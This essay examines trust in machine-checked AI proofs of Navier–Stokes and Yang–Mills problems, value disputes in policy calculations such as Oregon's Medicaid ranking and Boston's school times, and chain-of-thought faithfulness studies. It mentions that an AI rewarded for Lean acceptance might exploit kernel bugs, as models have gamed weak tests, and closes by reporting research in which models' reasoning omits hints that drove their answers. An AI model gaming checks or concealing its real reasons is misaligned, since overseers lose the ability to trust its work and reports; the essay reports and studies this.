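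The author of the proof needs no credentials, because Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks every step. It will reject a false step even if an AI system guessed every line or a helper program has a bug. An outsider still has to confirm that the author added no extra assumptions and didn't use the keyword `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a gap. After that, trust in the proof depends almost entirely on the kernel and on whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

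According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians can use a formally checked result with confidence, whoever published it. They have otherwise tended to rely on people they know and journals they trust, because none of them can personally verify every result they build on. Hardwig's physicists relied on one another in much the same way.

Kernels can have bugs, and developers have found some. An honest author is unlikely to hit one by accident. The risk is larger with an AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, because it might find a bug, just as other models have learned to pass weak tests. A good precaution is to run the proof through a second kernel that different people wrote.

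The statement is usually the greater worry, because the kernel cannot check whether it means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, which can change the meaning of a formula in ways that a casual reader would miss. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, describes a much worse case. Volunteers have tried to state famous open problems in Lean, including one about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms. According to the page, a two-dimensional toy model with no real connection to the theory would satisfy their version. The kernel could therefore accept a proof of that version that shows nothing about physics.

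SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point in August about ten results from OpenAI's model Astra. Because Lean had checked the proofs, nobody had to trust the model, but a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, which differ only in the kind of space the fluid fills, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under statements C and D, smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed.

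On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had set an unreleased model to work on the open prize problems a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and took 88 hours. In their solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches while its speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite and the force on it stays smooth. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean. OpenAI published both versions and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

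The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the Lean version as more important than the written proof, because anyone can check it without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Few people had any other way to judge the result. The written proof is 166 pages long, and in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they could hardly read it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it did not show which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. But Gómez-Serrano also said that the Lean code had compiled as expected, and that mathematicians therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

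The code can compile even if its formal statements do not match the problem it is meant to solve. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that by 20 September nobody outside OpenAI seemed to have announced a full audit, which would include checking that the statements match Clay's C and D. The mathematicians' confidence was reasonable, since these statements are far shorter than the proof and many experts had a motive to find fault with them. But at that point their confidence was based partly on nobody having reported a problem.

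The result is also narrower than many people assumed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without an outside force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) confirms that A and B remained open after the announcement. OpenAI was entitled to say it had settled the prize question as Clay wrote it, but someone who read only the headlines could easily believe a stronger claim than the kernel had checked.

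There was also an angry dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related equations. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, and OpenAI denies using their work. Twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement on 11 September criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians, but neither the statement nor the dispute affects whether the theorem is true.

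### A written proof that Lean had not checked

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that in at least two places Lean had checked something different from the 166-page argument.

They begin with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

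Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely to happen. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks that the two proofs use the same reasoning. If the written proof has a mistake that matters, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

The first example from OpenAI's proof is an estimate that limits how much one function can vary in terms of another. To control m derivatives of the first function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the second, and the Lean version uses m + 5. Lean has therefore confirmed a weaker estimate than the one in the paper.

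This discrepancy gives no reason to think the written estimate is wrong. The written argument depends on a certain sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid being finite. The terms shrink like 1/k³ at distance k from the centre, and the number of grid points at about that distance grows in proportion to k, so together those points contribute about 1/k², and these contributions have a finite sum. The extra derivative in the Lean version makes the terms shrink like 1/k⁴, which is faster than the argument requires. Still, a mathematician who used the written estimate in her own work would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked.

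The other example, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a bound on an effect of the fluid's pressure, used in a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place, and it comes from a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean bound cannot be converted into the written one, so the Lean check does not support this step as written.

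They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible and fits the way the models worked. But if so, wherever the two differ, mathematicians are struggling to read an argument that no computer has checked, and the argument that Lean did check has no written account. If the paper is meant to explain why the Lean proof works, it does not do so faithfully.

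Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs. Their argument rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't rule out comparing this paper with this code. They compared two passages themselves and found the work slow and delicate. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. But their questions had told it where to look, and they still had to check its answers by hand.

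### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had solved half of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions, but mathematicians had never proved that it exists in this sense. The other half, which OpenAI did not claim to have solved, is to prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

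This time OpenAI published neither version. It gave the material, including a 1,147-page written proof, to five physicists led by David Gross. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

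On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had compared the formal statement with the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released it later that month, after more criticism, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, but there is little sign yet that anybody has understood it.

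Woit does not think the result solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes proofs of "weak-existence" unless other techniques establish properties of the resulting theory. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of ever finer approximations has some limit, without showing much about what the limit is like. A reader of Woit's blog explained that this matters because a theory constructed in a complicated way might turn out to be trivial, meaning that its particles never interact.

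Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the rule, seem less worried. Jaffe is one of the five physicists who declared themselves satisfied, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Their opinion deserves a lot of weight, but the text that Woit quotes is clear, and his objection needs a direct answer. Lean cannot provide one, because both sides can agree that the code compiles and still disagree about whether the statement it proves is the one the prize problem requires.

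OpenAI's announcement also covered related theories, including one it called a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit calls that description fraudulent because the theory lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. He says the committee's assessments of the related theories are highly incomplete.

The weeks of secrecy did some harm even if the mathematics is right, because OpenAI had made its claim in public and outsiders had no way to find errors in it. Woit reports that other groups were using AI agents to write their own accounts of the proof from the code within hours of its release. But someone will have to compare those accounts with the code too before a reader can assume that they describe what Lean checked.

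### What a justification has to answer

Each of these cases raises three separate questions. The table gives the answers as they stood in November 2026.

| Result | Is it true? | Does the checked statement match the claim? | Does anyone understand why it holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | Formally checked by 2005 | Yes | The strategy, but not each case |
| Kepler conjecture | Formally checked in 2014 | Yes | The strategy, but not each calculation |
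| Colouring numbers up to 7,825 | Confirmed by a program proved correct | Yes | No |
| Navier–Stokes, statements C and D | Lean accepts the proof | Widely believed | Very little so far |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean accepts the proof | Disputed | The committee does not claim to fully |

Anyone who asks other people to believe a result has to show both that it is true and that it means what they were told it means. A kernel establishes truth better than any panel of referees, but only for the formal statement, so if the meaning of that statement is in doubt, the proof has not justified the public claim. Readers should probably be most suspicious about whether the formal statement matches the public claim. Checking this is also the best use of their effort, since even for a proof of a million lines they need to study only the statement and the definitions it uses.

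A person can be fully justified in believing that 7,825 is the limit without understanding why, just as she can rely on a calculator for a long multiplication. Tymoczko's worry about authority is much weaker here than it was in 1979 because people who distrust one another, unlike Simon's fellow Martians, can each run the check, with kernels written by different teams.

But people often want a proof to give them understanding as well as a reason to believe its conclusion. Buckmaster told NPR that insight into the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. An engineer who knows only that statement C is true can do almost nothing with it, because she does not know which features of that special force and vortex caused the breakdown, or whether anything like them occurs around a wing. Understanding also helps people notice a bad definition, because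 someone who knows why a theorem ought to hold is more likely to become suspicious when the formal version is too easy to prove.

The electoral commission could face the same questions if it published a Lean proof that no lawful map splits fewer than eleven towns. A voter would need to know that independent kernels had accepted the proof, and she would need someone she trusts, perhaps from the party she votes for, to confirm that the code defines "lawful" as the statute does and that the list of towns is complete. She could then reasonably believe the finding without knowing why the number is eleven. But if legislators later changed how much districts may differ in population, nobody could tell her whether eleven was still the minimum until the commission reran the search.

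## Whether the dispute is about the calculation or about the values put into it

A voter who cares more about close races than about keeping towns whole can oppose the electoral commission's map even if the calculation behind it is flawless. Neither a machine-checked proof nor a long track record will persuade her, because both show only that the program is good at meeting an objective she rejects.

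People who object to a calculated decision rarely say which part of it they object to. They may think that the arithmetic is wrong, that the program gave too little weight to something, that the losses fall on the wrong people, or that officials should have asked them first. An institution that mistakes one of these complaints for another may explain the arithmetic again to people who object to something else.

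### Values without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin began his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) by remarking that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and "experts or machines" can settle those. He thought that politics exists because people do not agree on ends. Berlin is the best-known modern defender of *value pluralism*, the view that there are several real values with no single scale that ranks them all. Liberty, equality and happiness are each worth having, but more of one often means less of another, and no formula determines how much of one to give up for another. Berlin thought that values were more than a matter of taste, and that someone who gives up some liberty for equality has lost something real, even if she chose well.

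Suppose a county can afford one new ambulance station and has three possible sites.

| Site | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 8 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Crossroads | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Valley | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |

The usual way to compare the sites is a weighted sum. The county gives each site a score equal to the average wait plus k times the longest wait, and picks the site with the lowest score. The weight k is the number of minutes the county would add to the average wait to take one minute off the longest. The town scores 8 + 30k and the valley 12 + 16k, so the county picks the valley if k is more than 4/14, which is about 0.29 minutes, or 17 seconds.

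The software can't work out k from the waiting times, because k is what people in the town and the valley disagree about. Someone has to settle their dispute before the calculation can start.

Using a weighted sum also assumes that one site is better unless the two are exactly equal. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a councillor thinks hard about the town and the valley and concludes that neither site is better. Engineers then find a short cut that takes five seconds off the average wait from the town. If she had thought the sites exactly equal, she would now have to think the town better. But she may reasonably still think that neither is better, in which case she didn't think them equal before, and no value of k describes her view.

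Ruth Chang accepts this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) but denies that such options are beyond comparison. Mozart, a composer, was plainly more creative than a very bad painter. If the painter improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step should make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Yet Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor exactly as creative. Chang says the two are *on a par*.

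On either account, the county could defend the valley as one of two reasonable choices, but it could not truthfully say that the calculation showed the valley was better.

Choosing the town shows only that the county's exchange rate, if it has one, is below 0.29. The choice therefore doesn't establish the rate, although an economist might argue that it does because the county has to build somewhere. The economist has a better argument when the same body makes many decisions. If a government spends £1 million to save one life on the roads and refuses to save lives in its clinics at £100,000 each, moving the money would save nine more people. Refusing to compare the two programmes does not save those people, so having no common weights does harm even where the weights are hard to defend.

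### A harm a century away

Suppose a flood wall costs 100 now and will prevent 1,000 of damage in exactly a hundred years. Economists convert the later sum into today's terms with a *discount rate* r:

value today = 1,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰.

At 1.4 percent a year the damage is worth about 249 today, so the wall is a bargain. At 5.5 percent it is worth about 5, so the wall is a waste of money. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a rate of about 1.4 percent, and William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, used about 5.5 percent in the model he published soon afterwards. (His rate fell over time as growth slowed, so a constant 5.5 percent exaggerates the contrast. At an average of 4 percent the damage would be worth about 20.)

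Most of this disagreement is ethical rather than technical. Both rates come from a formula by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, r = δ + ηg. Here δ is the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later, g is how fast people's consumption will grow, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A pound is worth twice as much to someone with half as much to spend if η is 1, and four times as much if η is 2. The last two rows of the table swap the growth forecasts.

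| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | 1,000 in a century is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 5 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 125 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 18 |

Growth is an empirical question that economists could in principle settle. Even if they did, the two valuations would still differ by a factor of about 14 or 26, depending on whose forecast proved right. This remaining difference comes from disagreement about how much the interests of later people count and how much more a pound matters to the poor than to the rich.

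The separation isn't complete. Stern thought that effects should not count for less just because they come later, and he included 0.1 percent only for the chance that humanity will not survive, which is an empirical guess. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that his model would match the returns that investors get. Those returns are facts, but the claim that they should decide what we owe to people not yet born is a moral one. He has a good argument for it. If investments earn 5.5 percent, the 100 that would have built the wall would grow to about 21,000 in a century. The people living then would rather have that money than the wall, though they will get it only if somebody invests the 100 and keeps the proceeds for them.

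### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, to more of its poor residents and to pay for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors and six other people had to rank every treatment. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described its method in a 1992 evaluation, which Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, submitted to Oregon legislators. For its first list, published in May 1990, the commission calculated

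cost / (benefit × years the benefit lasts).

Doctors estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. Interviewers then telephoned 1,001 residents and asked them to rate symptoms and disabilities on a scale from "as bad as death" to good health, and these ratings determined how much each improvement was worth. One set of ear operations cost $1,500 and had a benefit of 0.241 lasting 69 years, which works out to about $90 for each year of good health. Treatments with lower figures got higher priority.

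David Hadorn, a doctor who advised the commission, published some of the stranger results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth cost $38 and brought a benefit of 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated, cost $4,015 and brought a benefit of 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to just under $120 per year of full benefit, and tooth-capping ranked one place higher. By this formula, capping 105 teeth did about as much good as one operation for ectopic pregnancy.

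The commissioners were the first to object. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the plan for the state, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. Cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The formula did not allow for the possibility that one large benefit might matter more than many small ones of the same total size. DiPrete and Coffman conclude instead that it measured the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of treating it, which isn't quite right, since the telephone survey was supposed to measure importance.

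This was a dispute about values, but the calculation was bad too. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, reports that the doctor David Eddy blamed the problems on mistakes in the cost data, vague descriptions of health states, and the omission of values such as the "Rule of Rescue", the feeling that we must save an identifiable person from death if we can. Some of the survey's results are hard to believe. Respondents thought that stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea reduced a person's quality of life almost as much (by 0.370) as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372).

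Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list was meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness but was almost unrelated to those estimates, with a correlation of −0.08. The 1991 list, which the commission had not ranked by cost-effectiveness, had a correlation of 0.39. The commissioners had rejected the 1990 list because its results offended them, and its calculations turned out to be wrong as well.

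According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), a ranking by costs and benefits did not fully reflect public values. The commission's new method put treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, taking account of what people had said at hearings and community meetings. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by the earlier estimates of benefit, then moved some by hand. The plan was to cover the first 587 of 709 items.

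Other people objected that the plan would cut benefits for poor women and children already on Medicaid, while elderly and disabled people would lose nothing (Los Angeles Times, 1990). No ranking could have resolved this complaint, because the legislature had already decided whose benefits the list would cover.

In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, mainly because of the weights. Its lawyers said the telephone survey had turned stereotypes about disabled people into numbers. People without a disability tend to rate life with one as worse than disabled people do, and the commission had found the same pattern in its own survey. The lawyers also pointed out that the plan would cover liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis, but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol.

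DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners did not think their method was biased but reluctantly removed the survey results. They then had to rely more on their own judgement. According to the State of Oregon, the commissioners had adjusted over 70 percent of cases by hand under the old method. The federal objection may have been right, but federal lawyers could criticise the weights only because the commission had written them down, and removing the survey made Oregon's exchange rates harder to see.

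The commission made its weights explicit again in 2006, when it gave preventive care a weight of 95 and treatment of fatal conditions a weight of 40. It multiplied these by scores for the treatment's impact, its effectiveness and how often patients need it. If two treatments are equally effective and equally needed, preventive care needs only 42 percent as much impact as treatment for a fatal condition to get the same score. Many people would find that surprising, but they can at least see the weights and argue about them. The argument was still going on in February 2024, when Terdal thanked a committee of Oregon legislators for supporting a bill to ban a measure called the quality-adjusted life year from the ranking.

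### Boston's starting times

Boston's objective was much more carefully considered than Oregon's formula. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the program they built for the city's 125 public schools. From 2016 the district asked people what they wanted from the timetable and arrived at four main aims: to have more high school students start after 8 a.m., to have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4 p.m., to give priority to schools with many special education pupils, and to put any savings from busing into classrooms. The program looked for the timetable with the best weighted average of the district's aims.

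Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs before the district chose a plan. By their figures, the plan would have cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent and freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. They labeled it "Optimal" in their comparison of scenarios, but they could not prove that it was. Their program improved the timetable by changing a few schools at a time, so they could show that no small set of changes would improve it further, but they could not rule out a better timetable. The planner, by contrast, had proof that no better solution existed for her 20 towns.

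Little suggests that parents objected to this or to any of the arithmetic. The family whose school would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15 objected to what they would lose. The plan's four main aims measured how many students fell on the wrong side of 8 a.m. or 4 p.m., but not how far each school's time moved or whether parents could still get to work. Under those aims, moving an elementary school to 7:15 did not count as a loss. Parents could therefore fairly say both that the objective left something out and that the losses fell on them. The district's leaders later accepted part of a complaint about process when they said they wanted to involve the community more.

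Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that the district had "delayed" the plan to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints, but the district never used the new school times. They thought the program could include the families' concerns as further objectives. It could, but each new objective needs a weight, so adding one reopens the dispute about how much each concern should count. They also hoped leaders could decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". The community had agreed at most on a list of aims. Almost everyone can want teenagers to sleep longer and small children to get home before dark, yet disagree about how many teenagers must sleep longer to justify disrupting one family's morning.

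### Showing people the choices

A decision-maker can publish, instead of a single winner, all the options that no other option beats on every measure. Economists call this set the *Pareto frontier*. People can then argue about actual results, such as a 16-minute wait or a 30-minute one, without agreeing on how to weight the measures.

The frontier also shows which goals actually conflict. Boston could reduce both early starts for teenagers and late finishes for young children at little or no cost, so helping one group did not require harming the other. In a survey, however, families' favourite times differed widely even within one school, and Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

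A program that only varies the weights can miss part of the frontier. In the ambulance example, the crossroads is a natural compromise, and neither of the other sites beats it on both measures. But it never gets the best score, because the town scores better when k is below about 0.29 and the valley scores better when k is above that. The councillors would see the compromise only if somebody listed all three sites.

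With five or six aims, nobody can draw the frontier on a page, so someone has to choose a few options to present. An official who wants a particular plan can place it between two bad ones. Letting critics add their own options is a good safeguard.

Publishing the weight at which the answer changes also helps. The flood wall is worth building at any discount rate below about 2.3 percent. Stern and Nordhaus use rates on opposite sides of that figure, so the choice between them determines whether the wall is worth building. If everyone's rate were between 3 and 6 percent, they could all reject the wall without settling their philosophical differences.

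The federal lawyers used a test of this kind on Oregon's list. When the state, in its own analysis, replaced the survey's values with a constant 0.5, more than 120 treatments moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50, and one moved 161. The survey therefore affected the ranking. But a patient lost or gained coverage only if her treatment crossed the line at 587, so the number of treatments that crossed it would have been more informative.

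### Letting the people affected set the weights

If the weights are the problem, the people who will live with the decision could choose them. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this with a food charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received food compared pairs of possible deliveries, and a program used their choices to build a model of each person's priorities. The program then counted each model's output as a vote on where each new donation should go. The participants did not have to agree on a single set of weights, but they did have to accept the voting rule.

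The rule for combining people's values of k can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 people in the town think that k should be 0.1 and 40 people in the valley think it should be 0.7. The station goes to the valley if we use the average, which is 0.34, but to the town if we use the median, which is 0.1. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because someone in the valley can raise the average by saying 5 instead of 0.7. She gains nothing by exaggerating if we use the median, but the median doesn't reflect how much the minority stands to lose.

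Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. Oregon asked the general public to rate disabilities that most of them had never had. It could have asked only people who had them, but they tend to rate their lives as better than outsiders expect, so using their ratings would have given more weight to saving a disabled person's life and less to treating the disability.

The people who take part may also differ from those who don't. About 1,000 people attended Oregon's 47 community meetings, and only seven came to one of them. In Boston, fewer families answered the district's survey at schools with more disadvantaged students. Weights based on those answers would have favoured the families who had time to fill in the survey.

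### Judging the balance of errors

Ordinary people may find it easier to say which mistakes they would tolerate than to choose weights for a formula. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to check 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, it catches 450 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly stops 950 honest ones. On a lenient setting, it catches 300 and wrongly stops 95. The strict setting stops nearly six more honest claims for each extra fraudulent one it catches. Anyone can have an opinion on whether that is acceptable without knowing how the program works.

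Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, want regulators to look at such patterns of error for signs of whether an institution is serving the public or itself. An office ordered to cut spending, for example, may not mind refusing honest claims. If the errors are lopsided or fall mainly on one group, Cofone and Strandburg would require the institution to explain why or disclose more about its system. Publishing error rates doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people cheat, so institutions have few good reasons to withhold them.

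Unequal error rates do not prove unfair treatment. Suppose two districts each send in 1,000 claims, with 100 frauds in the first and 300 in the second. In both, the program catches 60 percent of the frauds, and 60 percent of the claims it stops are fraudulent. It wrongly stops 40 of 900 honest claimants in the first district, or about 4 percent, and 120 of 700 in the second, or about 17 percent. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect program can't equalise all three rates when the groups have different rates of fraud. Choosing which rate to equalise is a decision about values. Cofone and Strandburg avoid some of this difficulty by treating a disparity as a reason to ask further questions, not as proof of discrimination.

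The office also has to know which decisions were wrong, so it has to investigate a sample of the claims it paid as well as those it stopped. This remedy works only where a decision can be mistaken about a fact, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. It doesn't work for a decision to start school at 7:15, because no start time is factually incorrect.

### When an appeal to values is an excuse

People who have spent months on a plan often suspect that opponents talk about values because they dislike the result. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas said in an interview that K-12 Dive quoted. He had some evidence that the existing timetable was unfair. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and starting time was 0.78), and disadvantaged high school students tended to start earlier. The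 starting times dated mostly from 1990. Schools were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this.

Keeping the old times also gave some families' mornings more weight than others', although nobody had ever had to defend those weights. The figures do not show that the parents who protested came from the schools that benefited from the old timetable. But anyone who wanted to keep it should have been able to explain why the families it disadvantaged mattered less.

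Value pluralism is not a general reason to reject comparisons. As Chang's example of the bad painter shows, two values can lack a precise exchange rate and still be easy to compare when the difference is large enough. Someone who argues that Oregon should have funded every life-saving treatment before any dental care, because nobody can put a price on a life, would have to let thousands of people live with toothache so that one patient could have an expensive treatment that added a day to his life, and few people would accept that.

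Changing one's mind after seeing a result isn't a sign of bad faith. The Oregon commissioners chose a formula, disliked what it implied, and replaced it. They had learned something about what they valued, and the later comparison with published estimates suggests that their discomfort was also a good guide to errors in the data. To their credit, they wrote down a new rule and applied it to every treatment, including ones they had no feelings about.

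Critics of a plan can do the same. A Boston parent who thought the program ignored family life could have proposed that no school's start time move by more than 30 minutes, and the district could have rerun the program with that limit. She would then have seen how many teenagers would still start before 8 a.m. and how much money the classrooms would lose. If she accepted the new timetable even though her own child's start time still changed, her objection was probably about values. If she rejected every plan that changed her child's start time, even when it used the weights she had asked for, the district could reasonably have concluded that her objection was not about values.

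## Whether a plain explanation gives the real reasons and is understood

The Boston parent could judge a new timetable fairly only if the district told her truthfully how it chose the timetable and she understood the explanation. An official may clearly explain reasons that had nothing to do with the choice, or may give the real reason in words that leave the listener believing something false. Plain language doesn't prevent either failure and can make both harder to notice.

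### Reasons people give for their own choices

People can misstate their reasons without lying. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

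In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused a choice, so they infer a plausible cause. Outsiders who had only read a description of a situation tended to list the same influences as the people who had been in it.

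The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and may have kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have mattered only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied its influence was partly right. This objection doesn't apply to a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, in which 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some praised earrings that the person they had really chosen wasn't wearing, so the earrings can't have been the reason.

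Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about their own reasons. A planner who deliberately ruled out the roads that flood can report this accurately. She is less reliable about why one of two similar routes struck her as better, though she may be just as confident in that explanation.

### Reasons a model writes before it answers

Language models can write out steps before giving an answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. These steps look like a record of how the model reached the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether that record is accurate, using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. Some prompts included example questions whose right answer was always option A, and others included an answer suggested by the user. With these prompts, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36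 percentage points.

Turpin and colleagues asked a language model whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Normally the model answered yes, on the grounds that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples before the question all had the answer A, it chose A, "implausible", on the grounds that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

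Those models are long out of date. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write much longer chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the answer the hint pointed to, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

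*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and had little connection to their size. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was a false statement that the model had chosen that answer before. An overseer reading the reasoning would therefore find it easier to catch a model using a stolen answer key than one deferring to an expert or to its own supposed earlier answer.

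These figures also depend on how the researcher measures them. Young's main method, which used another model to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave an average of 69.7 percent. A keyword search, with three models classifying the unclear cases, gave 82.6 percent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first method and top by the second. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Quoting any one of these numbers as the rate at which models disclose their reasons would be unwise.

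Most users read only the final answer. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks models suppress the admission, but they may just be leaving most of their reasoning out of a short answer. Either way, a user who saw only the answer would rarely learn about the hint.

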